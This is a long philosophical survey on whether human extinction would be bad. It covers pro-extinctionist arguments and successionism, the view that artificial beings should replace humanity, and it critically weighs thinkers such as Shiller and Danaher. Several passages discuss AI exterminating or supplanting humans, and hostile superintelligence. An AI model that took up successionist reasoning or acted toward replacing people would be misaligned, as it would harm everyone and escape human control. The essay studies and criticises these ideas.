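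Knutzen has some sympathy with this but replies that science differs from the lights because it aims at something valuable and people find meaning in contributing to it. He adds that calling any progress pointless unless it increases welfare assumes what the argument denies. That is fair, but the comparison still has some force, because part of the attraction of a finished science is that someone would understand it. A perfect theory that no one could ever read would seem much less of an achievement.

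Knutzen accepts that the argument would give no reason to avoid extinction if humanity had never started projects of this kind, or had already finished them all. He offers it as one part of an explanation.

Conscious successors could complete many of these projects. Machines might finish physics sooner than people would, and if humans had willingly handed over the work, it seems natural to say that they shared in the achievement. It would be odd to say so if the machines had killed them to take it over. Unconscious machines could record every law of nature and use them to build things, but on many views no one would understand nature. Some human projects would also lose their point. For example, successors might have no use for a perfect constitution for human societies.

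Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard think that letting humanity end would wrong earlier generations, who made great sacrifices for those who would come later. In their view, those sacrifices are worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. Knutzen doubts that such obligations to the past explain why extinction would be bad. If they do, it is unclear whether successors could fulfil them, since presumably few of the people who made those sacrifices had machines in mind.

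### The only known moral agents

Ord and the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas suggest that extinction would be a loss even if humanity had finished every project. Humans are the only known moral agents. If there are no others, human extinction would remove moral choice from the universe, perhaps permanently. Ord suggests that being the only moral agents would make humanity important on a cosmic scale. Jonas argued that this potential loss gives people a duty not to act in ways that destroy the future possibility of beings who can take responsibility.

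If moral agency is valuable because it protects those who could be wronged, its loss might not seem regrettable in a world with no one left to wrong. Moral agency also makes wrongdoing possible, and humans have used their freedom to commit terrible crimes.

The comparison with the Moon overlooks other animals, many of which would survive human extinction and go on suffering from hunger, disease and injury. As far as anyone knows, only moral agents could decide to help them. Jonas would also reject the idea that responsibility is merely useful. In his view, the capacity for responsibility gives morality a place in the physical world, and morality would lose that place when the last being with the capacity died. Whether this is persuasive depends on whether one thinks the capacity is valuable even when it is misused.

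The possibility of other moral agents weakens the argument but does not defeat it. If the galaxy contains thousands of civilisations, human extinction would not end moral choice. But no one has found any others, so there is some chance that humans are alone, and wrongly assuming that others exist could be an irreversible mistake.

Uploads of ordinary people would presumably preserve moral agency. A conscious AI might be a better moral agent than humans if it understood the consequences of its actions more fully and was less tempted by anger or greed, but an unconscious one might not be a moral agent at all. An AI that exterminated humanity might still be a moral agent, and so keep the capacity that Jonas wanted to protect, but it would have misused that capacity by committing the worst crime in history.

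### Which losses successors could make good

The table compares two kinds of successor. Unfinished projects and moral agency have separate rows because successors might preserve one without the other.

| What human extinction would take away | Conscious successors with good lives | Machines without consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| The welfare of future people | Made good if there are enough successors and they live well enough | Lost |
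| The value of humanity itself | Lost | Lost |
| The future that present-day values depend on | Partly made good, if they continue what people care about | Mostly lost, though objects and records might remain |
| Unfinished projects | Partly made good, especially in science | Doubtful, since there may be no one to understand the results |
| Moral agency | Made good if they can act on moral reasons | Doubtful |

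If an asteroid left no minds on Earth, the loss would be complete under every argument, as far as anyone knows. The arguments lead to different conclusions only about succession. Someone who counts only welfare may see no further loss if flourishing machines replace us, while someone who values humanity for its own sake sees the same loss as after an impact. A person who accepts several of the arguments will think the machines make up for part of what was lost.

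The table leaves out the deaths. Successors who arrived by killing eight billion people would have done an enormous wrong, even if they then made up for every loss that successors can make up for. The table also leaves out the possibility that the successors suffer. On the welfare argument, a world of miserable machines would be worse than an asteroid impact that left no minds at all.

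## Whether extinction is always to be avoided

Bostrom acknowledged in 2002 that his definition of a bang assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing, and he mentioned two dissenters. In Greek myth, Silenus told King Midas that it was better not to exist, and the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argued for a similar conclusion. Collective suicide would be an existential disaster only if they were wrong, though Bostrom thought it extremely unlikely to happen.

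Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that many philosophers assume extinction would be bad or wrong and move straight to how to avoid it. Others have asked whether this is true, and some have concluded that a peaceful end to the species would be no loss, or even an improvement.

### Bad, wrong, or more important than anything else

Someone who says that humanity must avoid extinction may mean that extinction would be bad, that causing or allowing it would be wrong, or that preventing it should come before other aims. People often treat these as one claim, but each can be true without the others. If an undetectable asteroid killed everyone, that would be bad, but no one would have done anything wrong. And a person who thinks the world would be better without humans can still think it would be wrong to kill them.

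The claim about priority depends on how much would be lost. Suppose one programme would remove a 1 in 100,000 chance that all eight billion people die, and another, at the same cost, would certainly save 100,000 people from malaria. Counting only people now alive, the first saves 80,000 lives on average, so the second is better. But if Sagan's 500 trillion future people count too, the first is far better, because it preserves another five billion lives on average. Mogensen argues more generally that even someone confident that survival is good needs to know how good it is before deciding how much other aims should give way to it.

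Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that extinction is not necessarily bad on most plausible consequentialist views, which judge acts by their results. On these views, the main loss is the happiness that future people would have had, and large enough gains for the present generation could make up for it. Da Silva thinks such gains could justify hastening extinction even when humanity would otherwise have had a long and very good future.

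If every future life counted equally, each person alive today would need to gain the value of 62,500 good lives to make up for the loss of 500 trillion. The exchange is much easier to justify on a view that ranks outcomes by average happiness, because a long future of people slightly less happy than those alive today would lower the average. Da Silva's argument therefore refutes the claim that extinction must always be bad on such theories, but it gives little reason to expect a real case in which the exchange would be worthwhile.

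### Three arguments that a peaceful end need not be bad or wrong

In 1967 the Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson defended a version of the equivalence view, which holds that only the way humans die out can make extinction bad. He argued that the utilitarian goal of increasing happiness means making people happier rather than adding more happy people.

Narveson argued that couples have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. If a couple knowingly have a child whose life will be wretched, the child will suffer because of what they did, but if they decide against having a happy child, there will be no one to complain. The same applies if every couple in the world decides not to have children, so Narveson concluded that people have no obligation to keep the species going.

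Narveson's view is persuasive as an account of what people owe each other, but less so as an account of what makes the world better, because of the problem with "neutral" births that Broome identified. A defender of Narveson could accept that a childless world would be worse in some sense and still deny that anyone had a duty to prevent it.

Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion in 2017 from contractualism, a theory developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. An act is wrong, on this theory, if anyone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. People may object to a principle because of what it would do to them or to someone else as an individual, but not because it would make the universe less valuable. She considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

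- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause pain or death to people who already exist.
- It would cause them psychological harm, such as despair at being the last generation.

She ruled out the first reason because people who never exist have no standpoint from which to object, and the second because the loss of civilisation is not, in itself, a burden on any particular person. The other two reasons still make almost any violent extinction wrong, but not an extinction that has no unwanted effects on living people.

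In practice, if nearly everyone stopped having children, a few people who longed for grandchildren might be heartbroken. Contractualists would have to compare their heartbreak with the burden of bearing and raising a child against one's will, which seems much heavier. Others would have a reason to be considerate, but hardly a duty to have children.

*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) objects to what both Finneron-Burns and Frick assume about people who might never exist. It argues that contractualism does not require anyone to deny that existence can benefit a person. However, if people could complain about never having been created, every couple who used contraception might wrong a vast number of possible children. Contractualists have good reason to resist that conclusion, whether or not they think existence can benefit a person.

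Humanity will end eventually, and the philosopher James Lenman argues in *On becoming extinct* (2002) that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when. He thinks people can reasonably care about survival for local and personal reasons. They want others to come after them who will think about them and their work, much as they want children they can leave something they value to. But other concerns can outweigh this wish, and it would be wrong to satisfy it by creating many people whom one expected to suffer.

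Although everyone dies, it matters a great deal whether a person dies at 20 or at 80, because someone who dies at 20 loses sixty years they could have enjoyed. This doesn't show that the timing of human extinction matters, because a species has no experiences of its own to lose. Those who think the timing matters therefore need an argument for a further loss, such as the welfare of future people or the value of humanity itself.

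### Benatar's asymmetry

The South African philosopher David Benatar went further in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), which gives the best-known argument for the pro-extinctionist view. He makes four claims:

1. Pain is bad.
2. Pleasure is good.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if no one is there to enjoy it.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless someone exists who is missing it.

He then compares a life with never having existed, taking pain and pleasure separately.

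| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar thinks that never existing is better than existing when it comes to pain, and that existing has no real advantage when it comes to pleasure, because someone who never exists doesn't miss it. Most people would weigh 30,000 happy days against one headache and call that a wonderful life. Benatar counts the headache against starting that life but doesn't count the happy days in favour, so he thinks coming into existence is a harm, though in this case a tiny one. Since every life contains some pain, he concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, that people should not have children, and that it would be better if humanity died out.

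Benatar holds that a life that was not worth starting may still be worth continuing, because someone who already exists usually has an interest in staying alive. He therefore does not infer that people should kill themselves.

His main evidence for the third and fourth claims is that they explain some common judgements. People think it wrong to create a child who will suffer terribly, but few think it wrong not to create a happy one. No one feels sorry for the happy Martians who might have existed, yet it seems good that Mars is not full of Martians in agony.

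Narveson's account of who can complain explains the judgement about children without implying, as Benatar's explanation does, that every birth is a harm. Another possible explanation that avoids this conclusion is that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to benefit.

The asymmetry in the table also seems to require one standard for absent pain and another for absent pleasure. If the absence of pain is good even though no one benefits, it must be good impersonally, but by that standard the absence of pleasure looks bad. If things can be good or bad only for someone, neither absence is good or bad when the person never exists. Benatar replies that the absence of pain is good judged by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But that person would also have had an interest in pleasure, so the reply does not explain why only the pain counts.

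In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard draw a related objection from Elizabeth Harman's review of Benatar's book. People ordinarily say it is wrong to create a miserable life because existence harms the person who lives it. If so, it seems arbitrary to deny that a good life could benefit the person who lives it.

Kaczmarek and Beard support this with the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer they credit with helping to avert a nuclear war during a false alarm. Many people alive today would never have been born if the war had happened, so they cannot be better off than they would otherwise have been. Yet it makes sense for them to be grateful, which suggests that Petrov did something good for them. Someone could reply that preventing the war was good without being good for anyone in particular. Kaczmarek and Beard do not find this reply appealing, but the example is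 not conclusive because the reply is possible.

### How pro-extinctionists would end the species

Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction", and accepts only the second, in which people stop having children and die without being killed. He recognises that the last generation might have miserable lives, with no one younger to grow food or nurse the sick. He therefore suggests that "phased extinction", in which people keep having a few children for a while, might be justified, although he thinks each of those children would be harmed by coming into existence.

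The number of extra people would depend on how quickly the population shrank. If today's eight billion people count as one generation and each later generation is half the size of the one before, almost eight billion more people would be born before extinction. If each is a tenth of the size, about 900 million would be born, but every young person would have ten older people to support. A follower of Benatar would have to weigh the harm of these births against the hardship they relieved.

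Most other pro-extinctionists also reject killing. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", asks people only to stop having children. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that calls for everyone's death.

### Arguments from suffering and from nature

Schopenhauer thought that life swings between need and boredom, and that the Earth would have been better off as lifeless as the Moon. His follower Eduard von Hartmann still concluded that humanity should keep going for now. He hoped that science would eventually find a way to end all life in the universe, and humans could not find it if they went extinct first.

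Modern versions of the argument rely less on a theory of existence than on how some people live. An estimated 50 million people live in modern slavery and about 700 million in extreme poverty. If suffering counts for more than happiness, and no amount of happiness for some can make up for the worst suffering of others, then a future with more people may be worse than an empty one. The philosopher Simon Knutsson adds that future humans might have more powerful weapons and more excruciating methods of torture.

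Life has improved for most people over the past two centuries and could go on improving, which is a good reason to avoid extinction if happiness can outweigh suffering. This does not answer someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering, because even if only one person in a million were tortured, a population of ten billion would include 10,000 victims.

In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart objected to the theory that the only duty is to reduce suffering. He argued that, under this theory, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it. Nearly everyone finds this conclusion monstrous. People who give special weight to suffering can avoid it by accepting other duties too, such as a duty not to kill, but they then need to explain why preventing so much suffering would not outweigh those duties.

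Setting killing aside, Knutsson (2022) considers what people may do if they think extinction would be less bad than continued existence. He stresses that this view differs from calling extinction good, and argues that many ordinary acts are permissible. For instance, such people might argue that governments should spend less on settling space or deflecting asteroids and more on preventing gruesome violence happening now. He contrasts this with a website that urges activists to infiltrate and sabotage asteroid-deflection programmes.

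Views about extinction could also affect decisions in wartime. Knutsson suggests that someone desperate to avoid extinction might hesitate to help a country under attack, in case the conflict grew into a nuclear war. Someone who cared mainly about existing people might accept more risk to help the victims.

The environmental argument is that humans have done immense harm to nature and will probably not stop. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a post on a discussion forum, identifies this as the main stance of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. The argument assumes that animals, species or ecosystems have value apart from their use to people, which many people accept. But a much smaller population, or one that lived differently, could do far less damage, so the argument supports extinction only if humanity cannot change enough, or if the remaining harm would still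 outweigh everything good about human life.

The same post describes an argument that humanity deserves to die out as punishment for its atrocities. This argument has the weakness of all collective punishment, because it would punish people who did not commit those atrocities, including most people alive today and any child born next year.

It is hard to tell how many philosophers accept any of these arguments. In 2021 Torres invited philosophers and students to take an anonymous survey of about 50 questions, advertised in *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* on Daily Nous. Torres does not appear to have published the results. Some respondents complained about the wording. A reader asked whether the statement that a world without humanity would be "good" meant good in itself or better than a world with people in it. Someone with Knutsson's view might deny that such a world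 would be good in itself but accept that it would be better.

### Sidgwick and the debt to past generations

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with one person choosing celibacy, since others would continue the species. But he wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because it would prevent all future happiness.

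Sidgwick's remark fits the welfare argument that extinction involves a further loss, but it is unclear who would be guilty of the "crime". No couple could save humanity by having a child if everyone else refused, since one family is not a viable population. A law forcing people to have children would violate some of their most important freedoms. A utilitarian could answer that people should at least encourage each other to have children and make it easier to do so, which is much milder than calling every childless person an accomplice to a crime.

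In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue against human extinction on the basis of earlier generations' sacrifices. Their argument does not depend on duties to people who might never exist, and they apply it even to a unanimous decision to end the species.

Kaczmarek and Beard think that people who accept the benefits of past sacrifices have a duty to make good use of them. They illustrate this with a man called Jeff, who needs a liver transplant. Michael, a stranger, donates part of his liver to Jeff, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would say that Jeff wronged Michael by wasting the gift, although Michael had no duty to give it.

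Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replied that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also imagined giving her neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they would save it for their children's education. She thought they would betray no trust by spending it on a new kitchen, because they had never agreed to her plan, just as living people made no agreement with their ancestors.

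Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours do betray a trust, but may be justified in doing so. On their account, a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and the duty it creates depends on how much difference the living could make and how much they would have to give up to make it. They also say that no one has to sacrifice more than the original giver did, and that duties to the past should broadly fit people's own idea of a good life.

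These limits make the duty easier to believe in but weaken it as a reason against extinction. For someone who does not want children, raising them could be a very large sacrifice. The argument also applies only to sacrifices people made for posterity. A soldier who died to protect his sister did not necessarily entrust anything to people ten thousand years later. So the argument shows that a unanimous decision might still wrong someone, but not that the wrong would be serious enough to make the decision impermissible.

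### Childlessness, instant death and an asteroid

In each of three hypothetical cases, humans go extinct and leave no successors. In the first, everyone freely decides to have no children, and the last people live comfortably into old age. In the second, everyone dies instantly and painlessly, without warning. In the third, an asteroid strikes and the survivors of the blast starve in the dark.

| View | No one has children | Instant, painless death | Asteroid |
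|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Not bad | Very bad if death harms those who die; otherwise not bad | Terrible because of the suffering and deaths |
| Sidgwick's utilitarianism | Terrible because of the lost future | Terrible, mainly because of the lost future | Slightly worse still |
| Duties to the past | Wrongs past people, perhaps with good reason | Wrongs them if someone chose to cause it | Wrongs them if people could easily have stopped it |
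| Benatar | Better than continuing | Bad for those who die, but no one suffers afterwards | Terrible for those who die, but no one suffers afterwards |
| Environmental argument | Good for nature | Good for nature, though wrong to cause | Disastrous for nature too |

Equivalence theorists can disagree about whether it would be bad for everyone to die instantly. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death cannot harm us because we are not there when it comes, and an equivalence theorist who agreed with him would find nothing bad in this case. Most people think that death harms its victims by depriving them of the life they would have had, and an equivalence theorist who agrees with them can call this extinction the worst mass death in history. Contractualists would also condemn anyone who caused it, since every victim could reject a principle that allowed the killing.

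An asteroid impact is the only way of going extinct that is bad on every view in the table. Even the environmental argument doesn't support it, because an impact like Chicxulub could wipe out most other species along with ours. Pro-extinctionists who oppose killing may still disagree about whether to pay for a spacecraft to stop the asteroid. Benatar's asymmetry counts against starting new lives, but the people in the asteroid's path are already alive, so even his followers have a strong reason to help them.

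### The childless world with machines left behind

Suppose everyone freely chooses not to have children, but machines go on running the world after the last human dies. If the machines feel nothing and leave the rest of nature alone, most of the verdicts stay the same. Sidgwick would still see a vast loss of happiness, and Narveson would still see no victim. A follower of Benatar would have less need for phased extinction, because machines could grow food and nurse the last generation.

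If a childless generation left behind conscious machines that were numerous and happy enough, it would have committed no crime by Sidgwick's standard, and might even have improved the future. Benatar's verdict would become less favorable, because his asymmetry applies to any being that can feel pain. People who built such machines would have ended the harm of human births only by starting another series of harmful lives.

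The equivalence view's verdict would hardly change, since no human would suffer or die early in either version. But Narveson's duty not to create wretched people would presumably cover wretched machines, so the machines' builders could do wrong even if the childless couples did not. Lenman's reason for caring about survival would also be somewhat weaker if the machines remembered the people who made them and valued those people's work.

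On Kaczmarek and Beard's view, whether we should avoid being replaced by machines would depend on what the machines did with what humans left them. If a doctor had risked her life to test a vaccine for future children, machines could not use the results as she intended, but if she had risked it to preserve a library, they could still read the books.

If the machines covered the continents with mines and power stations, they would continue the damage humans had done to nature, whether or not they were conscious. On the environmental argument, the childless generation would then have given up its descendants for nothing. Knutsson's claim that extinction would be less bad than continuing does not apply to this case, because he means extinction in which nothing replaces humanity.

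## The argument for giving way to better successors

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for suitable artificial successors to replace humans. Some supporters merely would not mind this, while others think humanity has a moral reason to arrange its own end. A childless generation could leave machines behind without intending them to take over the world, but successionists think people might be right to intend it.

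### From Butler to the "worthy successor" meetings

The idea is older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a letter called *Darwin among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper. He wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be free of jealousy and greed, and thought humans might be better off in their care. But Butler did not welcome this, and he ended the letter, which is at least half a joke, by urging people to destroy every machine.

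The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed succession by machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected robots to inherit human culture and take it further than humans could. Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him as being less alarmed than other people because he saw such machines as our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children.

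Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards, has also compared AI to children. Kulveit quotes him as saying of children, "We guide them, teach them, but ultimately, they grow into their own beings", and adding that AI will be no different. Parents do hope that their children will outlive them, but AI that replaced humanity would also stop people from having children, which an ordinary child does not do.

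Others speak of evolution on a cosmic scale. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, cited in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a party in 2015 that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step". Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises meetings about a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes one held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, where Faggella told the audience that they could tie their moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes" or "ask the cosmic questions". He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry it further.

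The guests wanted different futures. One biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, although he thought only some people would do so. A researcher from a large AI company said he could accept the end of humanity because AI systems have learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI could remain a tool. Faggella told him that he was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

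It is hard to tell how many people hold such views. Vox calls them highly influential and notes that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, but people could attend without agreeing, as Carson did. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, thinks the believers are few but hold positions of great influence.

### Shiller's argument

Faggella's image of one torch lighting another does not explain why the first should go out. The philosopher Derek Shiller had already offered a reason in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, where he argued that humans and their successors would compete for the same resources. His argument has four premises and a conclusion.

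1. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
2. People will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives.
3. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that keep humans alive would do more good if they supported such beings.
4. Humanity could die out gradually without great cost to the people then alive.
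5. Therefore, once such beings are possible, people should arrange the extinction of humanity and leave the resources to them.

Shiller supports the first premise with a duty that most people accept, not to enrich themselves if later generations would lose much more. Climate change shows why this duty is puzzling. A century of burning coal affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so it also affects who is born. The people who suffer from the warming would not have existed without the coal burning. If their lives are still worth living, it has not made them worse off. Yet most people think burning the coal would be wrong, so they must care about the well-being of whoever will exist.

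Shiller then argues that anyone who accepts a duty not to make the future worse should also accept a duty to make it better. Suppose one policy leads to a generation with an average well-being of 50, and another leads to different people with an average of 80. Choosing the first policy lowers no particular person's well-being, because the people who would have averaged 80 never exist. We could equally say that this choice lowers future well-being by 30 or that it fails to raise it by 30, so if one is wrong, the other seems to be wrong too. Shiller adds that most large policies will do some harm in the far future, so people could hardly act at all if later benefits did not count in favour of acting.

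This is a good argument when the choice is between two human futures. Its premise does not depend on the disputed claim that adding happy people improves the world, because it can be read as comparing two groups, one of which will exist. It is less clear that well-being is all that matters when only one of the groups is human.

To support the second premise, Shiller points out that evolution shaped human bodies for survival and not for happiness. People's joints ache, their minds grow less sharp, and they want things they can never have. They can also be cruel for no good reason. Designers could leave these flaws out of our successors. Shiller assumes that avoiding vices like cruelty would be comparatively easy, but people who worry about misaligned AI doubt this.

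Shiller considers the objection that struggle and failure give human lives some of their depth. He replies that, if so, designers could give their creations the right amount of difficulty, and it would be an odd coincidence if humans already had exactly that amount. He adds that nobody feels lucky to be susceptible to cancer. Another objection is that medicine could improve humans until they no longer needed replacing. Shiller thinks it would be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that evolution did not make easy to fix, and that even perfect humans would need a great deal of food and space.

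Shiller's conclusion is milder than it sounds. He opposes forcing anyone to accept it, and no one would have to commit suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial successors for company. He leaves open whether people have an obligation to do this, and accepts that a right to have children may let them refuse. He claims only that it would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do. But in a footnote he says it is about as plausible that people should also wipe out all other animal life on Earth, which would free more resources and end the suffering of wild animals.

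### Insurance, offspring and inevitability

Someone can want artificial successors without wanting humans to disappear. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should prevent their extinction. They ask what to do if this fails, for instance because climate change has become irreversible. They suggest humanoid robots that would observe particular people and learn to reproduce their memories, voices, tastes and affections. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to replace her seriously ill daughter.

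Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that such robots would be conscious in the way humans are, but they think part of humanity's value would survive. The robots could behave morally, even without inner motives. As caretakers, they might also restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like those that had died out. The plan suits slow disasters, because if an asteroid arrived with little warning, the only successors would be those that people had already built.

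Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, describes the plan as an insurance policy. One objection is that the money would do more good if spent on avoiding extinction. Erler accepts the reply that no one can be sure of avoiding it, so some preparation for the worst is sensible. The plan would be less useful against a hostile superintelligence. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might defeat one, but Erler points out that any AI strong enough to protect the successors could presumably have protected humans too.

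Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that a superintelligence that killed everyone would be a kind of "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it. Erler doubts that a system designed as a tool and relentlessly pursuing a single goal would have the qualities they hope for in an heir.

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, bases his argument on what people alive today value. He begins with Scheffler's claim that much of this depends on others living after them. If that is right, people have a reason to support whatever makes it more likely that lives like theirs will continue. Danaher argues that artificial offspring would do this better than biological children, because they would be less prone to disease and could pursue human projects for longer. They would have to share many human values and interests, but not human genes.

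Danaher argues that genes don't matter by citing Scheffler's imagined infertile world, where people despair about more than their own families. But no one in that world has machines to succeed them, so their despair doesn't show whether a population of robots would be any comfort.

Danaher accepts that people could go on having biological children alongside artificial ones, so his argument gives a reason to create successors but not to remove humans. It could still support Shiller's argument, because if artificial offspring gave meaning to the lives of the last humans, dying out would harm those people less.

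Other people accept replacement because they think no one can prevent it. Kulveit quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that the only real choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to begin it. Their sentence is about technology and does not mention the end of humanity, but successionists can reason about replacement in the same way. Even if replacement were certain, that would not make it good, any more than the certainty of death is a reason to die sooner. The date would still matter, because at the present population and with lifespans of 100 years, a delay of 1,000 years would allow about 80 billion more human lives.

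| Proposal | Main reason | When humans would give way |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement (Shiller) | Successors would have better lives | Once people can create them |
| Insurance (Lavazza and Vilaça) | Some of humanity's value would survive | Only if humans could not survive |
| Offspring (Danaher) | Present lives would have more meaning | Perhaps never |
| Inevitability | No one can prevent it | Whenever it happens |

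### Whether successors would be conscious

Shiller's second premise, that artificial beings could have better lives, fails if nothing can go well or badly for them. Most people would say things can go well or badly only for conscious beings. Some philosophers disagree. They count achievement, knowledge or the satisfaction of desires as good even for a being that feels nothing, and a machine might have all of these.

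Erler tests this idea by imagining that you are offered extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker. You would acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or write a great novel without ever being aware of it, and no conscious being would read the book. Erler thinks few people would accept. For the same reason, a world of brilliant machines with no conscious observer would seem to have little value. Erler therefore thinks Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal would be much stronger if it called for conscious successors.

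Shiller replies that artificial parts are getting better at doing what neurons do, and that enough of them combined in the right structure should behave as a person does. People already believe that other animals have feelings because animals behave somewhat as we do and have similar processes in their heads. He calls it very reasonable to hold that no one could ever be sure that a machine is conscious. But he thinks this is a precarious reply for anyone who rejects the conclusion on moral grounds, because that person would have no objection left if scientists one day showed that the machines were conscious.

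Danaher goes further and argues that we cannot observe other people's experience either, so we have to infer it from their outward behaviour. He thinks that if artificial offspring behaved as though they were conscious, doubts about them should trouble us no more than doubts about future humans.

However, the two cases differ in how much other evidence there is. A neighbour who says that her tooth hurts shares my kind of nervous system, my evolutionary history and my words for pain. An AI system that has learned from human writing could produce those words because people so often wrote them. Lavazza and Vilaça describe Schneider and Turner's test, which consists of questions about ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies, on the theory that only a conscious being would grasp them easily. They add that advanced language models could easily pass unless their developers had limited them.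 A system trained on thousands of ghost stories can talk about leaving the body, whether or not it has any experience.

Doubt about whether machines would be conscious is a stronger objection to replacing humans with them than to creating them. If the machines turn out to feel nothing, a world where people live beside them still contains human lives, but a world where humans have died out to make room for them may contain nothing that matters except the lives of other animals.

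Consciousness may not be enough either. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that successors should be clearly distinct individuals and should have art and curiosity. It notes that even a machine designed only to make paperclips would study physics to build better paperclip machines, but would have no such reason to write music. Great scientific achievements would therefore be poor evidence that a successor was worthy.

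### Partiality towards humans

Even if the successors would be conscious and happier than we are, someone could reject the first premise, that people should improve future well-being whoever enjoys it, on the grounds that it is permissible to favour one's own kind. Shiller expects this reaction and attributes it to attachment. He warns that similar attachments lead to well-known biases in favour of one's own sex or race. According to Vox, Page had the same thought when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism".

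Bernard Williams defended attachment to humanity in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who come to Earth, study human history and conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thought the proper response to a person who found their reasoning sound and offered to help them was to ask, "Which side are you on?" For him, loyalty to humanity did not depend on humans ranking highest from the universe's point of view. Vox answers the successionists similarly, arguing that value is always value to someone and that we are valuable to ourselves.

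Parents would not exchange their daughter for a cleverer and kinder girl, and they would be offended by the suggestion that she had to earn her place in the family. It seems strange to call this partiality a prejudice, and if it is acceptable towards one's family, perhaps it is also acceptable towards one's species.

One reply is that racists also claim to be standing by their own. Williams thought the two cases differed because racists usually support their preference with false claims about other people, while being human can count as a reason without any further claim. Most racists do make such false claims, but someone could be loyal to a race without believing anything false about the others, and that loyalty would still be objectionable.

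A better defence of this loyalty limits what it permits. Parents may pay for their own child's music lessons instead of a stranger's, but they may not push the stranger's child off the stage. Similarly, declining to create happier beings would harm no one, but enslaving or killing conscious machines would harm them badly. Partiality can therefore be a reason to keep the world under human control, but it does not excuse mistreating machines that already exist.

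Shiller could answer that his plan would let a daughter live out her life and would replace only descendants her parents will never meet. This does not defeat the objection, because people often care about their grandchildren before they are born, but the attachment weakens for more distant descendants. Humans in 10,000 years may have little in common with us apart from biology. Partiality is therefore a better reason to reject replacement in this century than to rule it out forever.

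### The claim of what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a form of what Mogensen calls "conservative valuing", on which people have a reason to keep a valuable thing even when something somewhat better could replace it. He was thinking partly of his own Oxford college, whose character he wanted to preserve even if changing it would have improved the college. Cohen, a socialist, did not apply this reasoning to injustice, because he wanted to conserve only what was valuable.

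Like partiality, this objection challenges the premise that people should bring about whatever future has the most well-being. But it does not apply only to humans. Aliens who had come to love human music and humour would have the same reason to want humanity to survive.

Shiller challenges his critics to name something valuable in humans that successors could not have too. He considers naturalness, which artificial beings lack by definition, but dismisses it as ad hoc. Cohen's argument avoids this challenge because it requires only that humanity exists and is valuable, whether or not successors could have all the same qualities.

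Shiller comes closer to Cohen when he considers whether people should preserve humans for the sake of diversity, as they preserve gorillas or blue whales. He replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than humans, and that humans have done enormous damage to the variety of the natural world. He also says that valuing a species does not mean preserving it whatever the consequences. Cohen could agree, since he did not think the case for keeping existing things was absolute. A large enough gain might outweigh it, but neither philosopher explains how to tell how large the gain must be.

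Shiller's last reply is that people could keep a token number of humans in small communities. This might satisfy someone who valued humanity only as a species, but it would not satisfy someone who valued human cities, languages and sports. Even a small country such as Iceland needs several hundred thousand people to maintain its own literature and universities.

### Consent

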